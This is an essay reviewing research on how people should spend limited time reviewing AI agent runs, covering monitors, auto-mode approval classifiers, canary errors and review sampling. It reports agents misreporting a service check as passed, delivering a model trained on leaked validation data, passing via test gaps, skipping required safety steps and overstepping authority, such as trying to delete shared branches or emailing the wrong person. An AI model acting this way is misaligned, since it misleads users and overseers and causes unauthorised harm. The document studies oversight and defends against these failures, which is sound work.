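The evidence for one decision is often scattered across a long record. The program that builds the graph uses fixed rules and no language model. In a transcript, it treats each paragraph the agent wrote and each tool call with its result as a separate piece of evidence. It groups each user request with the actions and replies that followed from it, sorts these groups by task, and links tasks that refer to one another.

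For code, the program groups each result, such as a returned value or an error, with the conditions and operations that lead to it. It then links functions that call each other or pass data. The monitor receives the functions that the documentation mentions, the functions directly linked to them, and the matching passages of text.

The graph helped all eight monitors locate the changed lines in SilentSwap, with gains of 0.05 to 0.23. It helped less with FeedbackTrace, where the largest gain was 0.10 and GPT-5.6 Terra did very slightly worse. It also reduced false alarms for most monitors. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions that needed attention and only 16% of those that didn't, but GPT-5.6 Luna still flagged 84% of the sessions that didn't.

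The monitors did worse on longer records. In the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions, with a median of about 9,500 tokens, three monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time on average. In the longest third, with a median of about 86,000 tokens, they did so 42% of the time, or 53% with the graph. The long sessions may also have been harder for reasons other than length.

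The monitors' main difficulty was recognising why the user would object, rather than finding the evidence. Even with the graph, the same three monitors failed to identify the decision fully in 55 to 59 of the 100 sessions, according to one of the two models that graded them. In every one of those failures, the material the monitor received included the relevant events. People reviewing their own agent's work have an advantage here because they know more about what they wanted.

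### Five research tasks

Sun and colleagues then added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software prompts Codex to review its work against checklists after it reads a plan and before it ends a reply. The researchers adapted five tasks from publicly documented problems and ran each once with the review and once without.

| Task | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a classifier's threshold when the plan gives no priority between accuracy and recall (the share of true cases found) | Chose accuracy, which rose from 0.70 to 0.80 while recall fell from 1.00 to 0.33 | Asked the user, who chose accuracy |
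| Compare a search method with a saved baseline | Switched to backup code after an error and did not notice that this changed the random numbers | Restored the original random numbers, reran the comparison and told the user |
| Pick the best classifier | Delivered one that got 90 of 120 cases right instead of 86, after training partly on altered validation data | Found the leak, told the user and kept the baseline |
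| Speed up a pipeline and check a live service | Reported that the service check had passed, although it had only reused a stored response | Told the user that the live connection remained unverified |
| Compare two training methods | Recommended the one with the higher score, after 167 trials of it and one of the other | Kept the best result but told the user that the unequal search could explain the gain |

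Each unreviewed run finished its task, and its result could be reported as good. In the threshold task, the user chose the priority Codex had already assumed, so the review did not change it. The review's measured effect on the final outcome would be zero, but the user could just as well have preferred recall, as someone screening for a disease might.

A single pair of runs per task can't show how often the review would help, since Codex might have behaved differently on another attempt. The checklists also covered changes to data, randomisation and budgets, which were the subject of several of these tasks, so problems nobody had anticipated would be a harder test.

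### Good results from poor work

An agent can also reach a correct result through careless work. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests. It compared each run with a map of known routes to a solution, built by merging the other successful runs for the same task. A run scored well if it covered similar ground and progressed from exploring to editing to testing. It lost points for going backwards and for blindly repeating failed attempts.

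Of the passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored below a cutoff and were labeled "Lucky Passes." The cutoff was the score that best separated passing runs from failing ones in an earlier sample, so these runs passed despite scoring like failing ones.

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
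| A short run with no checking | 19 |
| A valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 15 unusual approaches don't seem to be flaws. The 41 partial fixes are more serious, but they make up only 3.6% of the passing runs, while maintainers would have rejected half in METR's study. The two studies used different runs, but the gap suggests that a disorderly process is a poor predictor of which fixes a maintainer would reject.

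The share of passes that were lucky also varied between models, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of the time, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky.

A success score would miss many important decisions. If an edit is already correct, skipping the tests afterwards doesn't lower the chance of success. Repeated failed attempts might lower it, but it recovers when one attempt works, and a reviewer who looks only at failed runs won't see the attempts in runs that eventually succeeded. Sahoo and colleagues argue that the same habit could do damage in projects where tests are expensive or actions are irreversible.

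*ProductWebBench* (2026), a benchmark for building and editing websites, includes runs where the damage was temporary. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited a dental practice's site and completed all ten parts of the job, but something that had worked at an earlier stage broke 11 times, and the agent repaired it each time. Of 674 completed runs, 38 broke something in this way and still ended with every main check passing. Temporary damage to a test copy only wastes time, but on the live site patients might have been trying to book while something was broken.

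### What the agent did not do

Sometimes the important decision is something the agent left out. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety step that the task requires but the agent never takes. In one run, an agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The functional tests passed and the agent stopped, but it had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working indefinitely.

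On a set of security-sensitive coding tasks, some runs passed the functional tests but failed the safety tests. For an agent based on GLM-5.3, an omission contributed to a safety failure in 56.92% of the runs that passed the functional tests, and a forbidden action contributed in 30.00%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.60% and 33.52%. A language model assigned these causes, so the exact split is uncertain.

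Scoring each action in an agent's run misses the steps the agent didn't take, because the run has no entry for them. By contrast, baseball records a ball or a strike even when the batter doesn't swing, so an analyst can value that choice.

Adding the safety test to the definition of success only partly solves this. Suppose an agent creates a temporary file of customer data at step 10 and submits its work at step 40 without deleting the file. At step 10, the chance of a safe finish might fall from 1.00 to 0.70, because agents sometimes forget to delete such files. It might then fall gradually to 0.50 by step 39 and drop to 0 on submission. The largest drops occur when the agent creates the file, which the task required, and when it submits, which happens in every run. A reviewer sent to either step would still have to notice that the agent never deleted the file.

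Models often miss omissions when they review agent runs. Feng and colleagues tested 14 models on 120 runs containing 339 omissions. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of them, and no model listed exactly the right omissions for more than 10% of the runs. Five of the stronger models found 43% on average when at most four actions had followed the event that created the earliest obligation, but only 25% when more than 16 had. After the researchers trained a small model on 40,000 artificial examples, it found 57.52%.

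They also tested whether this helps an agent. When an agent first tried to finish, the trained model listed what was still missing, and the agent could then continue. The number of tasks that passed both the functional and the safety tests rose from 12 to 28 out of 186. Asking the agent to recheck for safety problems raised it only to 15. The end of the run is a sensible place to look for omissions, since before then the agent may still do the missing step.

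### Rare and irreversible harm

For harm, an analyst could keep a second score next to the chance of success:

H(t) = the probability that the run causes a given harm if the agent carries on after step t

A step that raises H is dangerous even if it doesn't change the success probability. But H is hard to measure when the harm is rare. If the true chance of harm is p, then n continuations are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 9%, 32 continuations would all be harmless about 5% of the time, so 32 harmless continuations rule out only chances above roughly 9%, at 95% confidence.

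| Continuations, all harmless | Chance of harm they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 32 | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Measuring H to within 0.1% after each of 60 steps would take about 180,000 continuations for a single run.

Small chances matter when the damage is large. Suppose a cleanup command has a 1 in 2,000 chance of deleting a company's database, and the company considers that as bad as 5,000 failed tasks. The expected damage equals 2.5 failed tasks, but a value drop can represent at most one, because a single run can lose at most one success. Yet if 32 continuations were run from just before the command, there is a 98% chance that none of them would delete the database.

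A rare harm also becomes likely over enough runs. At a 0.1% chance per run, it would occur about ten times in 10,000 runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once enough people use a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

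Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. It draws samples from an altered model that causes the harm more often, then corrects for the alteration. If a harmful output is 10,000 times as likely under the altered model, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of an event.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues made such altered models by adjusting the original model's weights. This was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. With 128 samples each, the estimates could still be wrong by a factor of about 16.

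That is impressive for such rare events, but the two models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The correction also multiplies together one ratio per token, so small mismatches accumulate over long outputs, and agents' runs are very long. Yang and colleagues also considered using H itself to find where the harm lies. They point out that computing H exactly would already solve the original problem, because H before the first token is the unknown probability of the harm.

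### Changing the definition of success

One could reply that all these cases show a fault in the tests, not in the method. Value drops work for any outcome that someone can check, so the outcome can include side effects and the user's wishes as well as the task. Sawarni and colleagues did something similar by using rule violations as an outcome.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how this could work. It contains 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a program that checks both whether the agent reached the goal and whether it stayed within its authority. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised side effect, such as contacting the wrong person. If the outcome included both checks, a step that emailed the wrong person would show a clear drop. Models that reached the goal about equally often differed by a factor of 4.7 in their rates of such side effects, so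 the authority check measures something the goal check misses.

The changes in SilentSwap support the same reply. Each of the 500 changes has its own test that fails when the change is present, so a success score that included those tests would detect them all. But Sun and colleagues could write the tests because they knew which behaviour had changed. A company would have to think of the right test before the agent made the mistake.

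This is hardest when the user's wishes are unclear. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents overstepped their authority in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous requests, compared with an average of 8.4% on the others. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements, such as protecting someone's privacy, and the best model passed 48.3% of them. In both studies, the researchers had settled the right answer in advance, but a real user may not have written one down.

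A simulated user could supply some of the missing wishes. *SWE-INTERACT* used one to reveal the requirements of coding tasks bit by bit, which roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. But the original tests still decided the result, so all the wishes existed from the start. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned real sessions into tasks with a simulated user, and human annotators couldn't reliably tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Its simulator works best when the goals are clear and the results are measurable, and it covers ambiguous, open-ended work poorly.

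Another possible outcome to score is whether the user would object. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded sessions, counts it as pushback when a person corrects the agent, interrupts it or changes the approach because of what it did. It doesn't count the person adding information that the agent couldn't have had. This definition is workable for real messages, but using it to score continuations would require a model to predict objections that nobody has made yet. The best monitors in FeedbackTrace scored only about 0.5 on a related task.

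Some wishes don't exist until the user sees the choice. In the threshold task, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more, so no test could have settled it. An analyst could still calculate the score separately for each plausible wish. Suppose Codex is equally likely to pick either threshold. Before the choice, the chance of satisfying the user is 0.5 whichever measure they prefer. After Codex picks the more accurate threshold, the chance is 1 for a user who wants accuracy and 0 for one who wants recall. The average would stay at 0.5 and hide the change, just as gains and losses would cancel in leverage without the absolute values. The gap between the two scores would show that this was a decision for the user.

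Someone still has to list the plausible wishes first. SpecGAP comes close to testing that skill, and the best monitor reached an F1 score of 0.56 even though it could read the finished code.

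## How should limited reviewing time be spent?

A success score can't be the only guide to what people review, because it misses rare harm and anything its tests leave out. It also gives no sign of how many errors it has missed. A sensible procedure would combine four things:

- Fixed rules hold irreversible actions until a person approves them.
- A score ranks the remaining steps, and people review the highest.
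- People also review a few steps drawn at random from the rest.
- Somebody plants known errors among the reviewed steps, to measure how many the reviewers catch.

Jarmak (2026) recommends a similar order in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*: exact rules first, then language models as judges, then a person for the final verdict. Jarmak concedes that this order comes from one practitioner's account and that nobody has measured whether it works best.

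### Rules for actions that cannot be undone

Rules suit actions where one mistake could do serious damage. For example, a rule that requires approval for every database deletion works even when nobody can measure how likely a disastrous deletion is.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring explicit approval for every action that is irreversible or visible to outsiders. When nobody is available to approve, the agent would do only work it can undo, such as changes to an isolated copy of the system. Agents would also ask about unfamiliar cases. For example, an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 would check with someone before its first refund of $1,000 or more.

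Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with an automatic check, works partly this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the agent can freely read files and edit the project's own files, because people can inspect those edits later. A language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks riskier actions against more than twenty block rules, including rules on overwriting a project's history, switching off logging and releasing software to customers. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

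The hard part is deciding whether the user has already given permission. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent tried to delete the shared copies, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

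A stricter rule removes that judgment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should now never approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But even strict rules don't cover dangers that nobody thought to list, and every rule that requires approval adds interruptions.

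### A day with time for 50 reviews

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 steps in a day, 10 of which contain serious errors, and its staff have time to review 50 steps. Assume for now that the staff notice every error in the steps they review. They review the 40 steps with the highest scores, which contain 6 of the errors, and 10 more drawn at random from the other 960.

| | Steps | Serious errors | Reviews | Average errors found per day |
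|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 40 | 6 | 40 | 6 |
| All other steps | 960 | 4 | 10 | 0.04 |

The score is clearly useful here, since reviewing 50 steps drawn at random from all 1,000 would find only one error every two days. Judged by errors found, the ten random reviews look like a waste, because they find about one every 24 days and the next ten steps on the ranked list would probably contain more.

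The random reviews are worth doing because they show how much the score misses. Each of the 960 steps has a 1 in 96 chance of selection, so each error found at random stands for 96:

estimated missed errors = 96 × errors found at random

The estimate for a single day is useless because it is nearly always 0 and occasionally 96. Over 100 days, the staff can expect about four finds. Four finds would give an estimate of 4 × 96 ÷ 100 = 3.8 missed errors a day, close to the true figure of 4, but they are compatible with anything from about 1 to 10 missed errors a day at 95% confidence. That range rules out a score that misses 30 errors a day, but it is too wide to tell a good score from a mediocre one.

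If the staff reviewed only the flagged steps, they would learn none of this, because they would find 6 errors a day whether the other 960 steps contained no errors or a hundred.

Jarmak recommends including the kinds of unflagged steps where the score is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the real mix of steps. Suppose 160 of the 960 steps are edits, and these contain 3 of the 4 missed errors. Reviewing five edits and five other steps each day would find about ten missed errors in 100 days and reduce the standard error of the estimate from about 2.0 to 1.6 errors a day. Reviewing eight edits and two other steps would find about 15, but the standard error would rise to 2.1 because each error found among the other steps would then represent 400 errors.

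Another reason to keep some of the review random is that people and trained systems can adapt to a known, fixed selection rule.

The ranked list also produces false alarms. In this example, 34 of the 40 flagged steps are harmless. Jarmak points out that flagging 1% of harmless actions produces 10,000 false alarms per million, so a company should work out the expected number of reviews before it chooses a threshold. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in most flagged steps may also start to skim.

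### How closely people look

Usage figures for Claude Code suggest that people miss a lot. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions entirely or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

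Users examine some requests more closely than others, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections will reflect taste, and a plan is easier to judge than a shell command because users know what they asked for. Even so, reviewing plans seems a better use of attention than reviewing single commands, because the most damaging mistakes in the coding runs researchers have measured were often wrong ideas about what to do.

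Anthropic also tested people directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts.

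A careful developer would probably do better. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But the gap is so large that correcting for these problems is unlikely to reverse it for routine prompts. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves.

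Besides getting tired, reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Jarmak describes similar research on pathologists, in which time pressure made such errors more severe but not more frequent. A high score or a confident explanation could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

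Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage builds up over time because people who supervise automation get less practice at the work itself, and so are least prepared when something unusual happens. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, so it is a better reason to try these measures than a guide to how well they work for agents.

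Making reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the machine's can reduce overreliance on it. Jarmak summarises a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants, in which measures of this kind had this effect but explanations did not. The most effective versions were also the least popular, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

This suggests that the procedure here should mix the flagged and random steps and hide the scores at first. Otherwise reviewers would probably skim the random steps, and the estimate of missed errors would be too low. But reviewers would also lose the evidence behind each flag. Jarmak wants that evidence attached, because a reviewer who sees only a score must either repeat the investigation or trust the machine. Showing the evidence after reviewers make a first judgment seems a reasonable compromise.

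Reviewers also need the power to act on what they find. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, lists four conditions for effective oversight. A person must know what the agent can and can't do, and be able to see what it is doing, direct it, and intervene in time. Passi and Singh argue that companies tend to supply pause buttons and approval prompts but neglect the knowledge people need to decide when to use them.

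Passi and Singh therefore ask employers to set aside time for oversight and to name who may halt a run, revoke its access or demand that it be repeated. Jarmak suggests putting a real rejection through the system to see whether it stops anything. If it doesn't, review has no effect, however well people choose the steps to review.

### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend routinely checking reviewers by planting known errors, which they call canaries, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. If a reviewer misses too many, the company can give them a break, move them to other work or offer retraining.

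Reviewers can also use planted errors to correct the estimates from random review. Suppose the staff in the example notice only half of the errors they read. They will find 3 flagged errors a day instead of 6, and about 2 errors in 100 days of random review instead of 4. They will estimate that the score misses 1.9 errors a day, when the true number is 4. If they catch 20 of 40 planted errors, they can divide 1.9 by 0.5, the share they caught, and get 3.8.

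With this correction, the company can see that reviewers overlook about 3 errors a day and are never shown about 4 others. A better score would help only with the errors reviewers aren't shown, while rest, training or a clearer display might help with the ones they overlook. Planting one error a day would use 2% of the reviewing time, and after 40 days the estimated catch rate would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

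The main weakness of planting errors is that they may be easier to spot than real ones. Inserting a dangerous command is simple, but faking a plausible wrong diagnosis and twenty steps of work that follow from it is much harder. The catch rate would then overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, and the corrected error estimate would still be too low. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted errors.

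A planted error must also never take effect. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the command didn't run it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to rate staff. People might then concentrate on catching the planted errors. Reporting results for a team instead of for each person would reduce this risk but make it harder to notice who needs a break.

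### Making each interruption count

Agents also use up people's attention by asking questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent may ask at most one, two or three questions per task, a limit they call an interruption budget. Messages that the task's rules require, such as identity checks, don't count towards the budget.

Eight language models handled shopping and customer-service tasks in four domains. Another model played the user, who began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. With no limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers measured the burden on the user as

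cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability

A language model scored reading effort and avoidability, each from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the agent could have looked up the answer. Asking a customer to confirm their only order is avoidable, but asking whether they would accept a particular replacement is not.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
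|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer measure, because agents that asked nothing already earned most of the reward. Limiting agents to one question lost half of the gain from asking. Allowing a second question recovered much more of that gain than allowing a third, which supports a small budget over either extreme. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without a firm limit, cut the cost by only 16%.

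The content of the questions mattered as well as their number. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher calculated demand on the user's attention more tiring 75% of the time. Length had little to do with these judgments, and the tiring questions were mostly the ones not worth asking. When agents checked each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said, the demand on attention fell by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same check gave slightly worse results than no check at the same level of attention.

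However, a budget doesn't make an agent raise the right issues. On the shopping tasks, even agents allowed unlimited questions uncovered only 31% of the requirements the user had withheld. In a separate test on research questions, budgets reduced the demand on users' attention by only 15.6% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points, from 32.7. The study also used simulated users, who don't get tired, so it can't show whether people answer more carefully when an agent asks less often, which is one of the main reasons to have a budget.

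A better display can also save reviewers' attention. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents. By contrast, a researcher in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed could check an analysis of walking flies with one graph. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong.

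Such a check is quick, but it takes an expert to think of it, and it catches only some errors. For example, if the agent mixed up two ways of numbering video frames, every label would shift by one frame and the graph would still look plausible.

*From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing people what might follow from an action before they approve it. In the paper's example, a travel agent program suggests a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. The user sees that this option has a 30% risk of delay, and can compare it with a later flight that costs $50 more without that risk and a route through another airport. This could help when the user's wishes are unclear until they see the options.

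He and Lim have not tested the idea on users, and they point out several problems. A language model may imagine futures that are too optimistic or omit something important, and several long previews could tire the reviewer more than the original question. If someone can restore the run, the previews could be real continuations instead. These would be more trustworthy, but producing them at every decision would take time and computing power, so they seem suitable only for a few important decisions.

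### The comparison that would test the idea

The most direct test of decision scoring would have the same reviewers spend equal hours on steps chosen in three ways: by highest score, by a simple rule, such as picking the plan, the first edit and the last step before submission, or at random. Each day would use one method. The order of the days should be random, and the reviewers shouldn't know which method is in use.

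The comparison with simple rules, such as reviewing the agent's first edit, matters most because almost any sensible method should beat random selection. In Shen and colleagues' coding runs, the steps around the first edit contained more than half as much of the lost chance of success as the steps around the one the best judge chose. A score that takes hundreds of continuations or a large model to produce has to improve on a rule that takes almost no computation.

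Suppose that, in the invented company, 50 reviews a day would find about 6 errors when chosen by score, 4 when chosen by rules and 0.5 when chosen at random. About three days of each method would usually be enough to distinguish the rules from random selection. To have an 80% chance of a significant difference between the score and the rules, the company would need about 20 days of each. These figures assume that errors are independent, but errors in the same run often share a cause, so a real trial would need longer.

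The trial should compare the final results of the runs as well as count the errors found, because finding an error doesn't always lead to a better result. This comparison should include any harm the success score doesn't measure, and it would take far more data than counting errors.

A fourth condition could let reviewers choose what to review. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) gives some reason to think they would choose badly. In its experiment, 26 people played a naval game in which they divided aircraft between attack and defence, with advice from two AI programs. They learned their final score only after up to seven rounds of decisions. After a poor result, they often failed to identify the decisions that had caused it and changed others that had little to do with it. The study was small, and its players had less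 time to think than someone reading a transcript would.

None of these studies compares scores, rules and random selection using human reviewers, and there may be no published trial that does. In September 2026, Krentsel and colleagues were still calling for comparisons of human-driven, fully automated and selective workflows. The nearest result seems to be from a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues, which Jarmak summarises. Passing only selected cases to people, instead of having them oversee everything, raised the detection rate by about 15% when 1% of harmless cases caused false alarms. The cases came from a test of covert misbehaviour by agents, not from ordinary work. The experiment compared selective review with full review, so it doesn't show that a score would beat a few simple rules.
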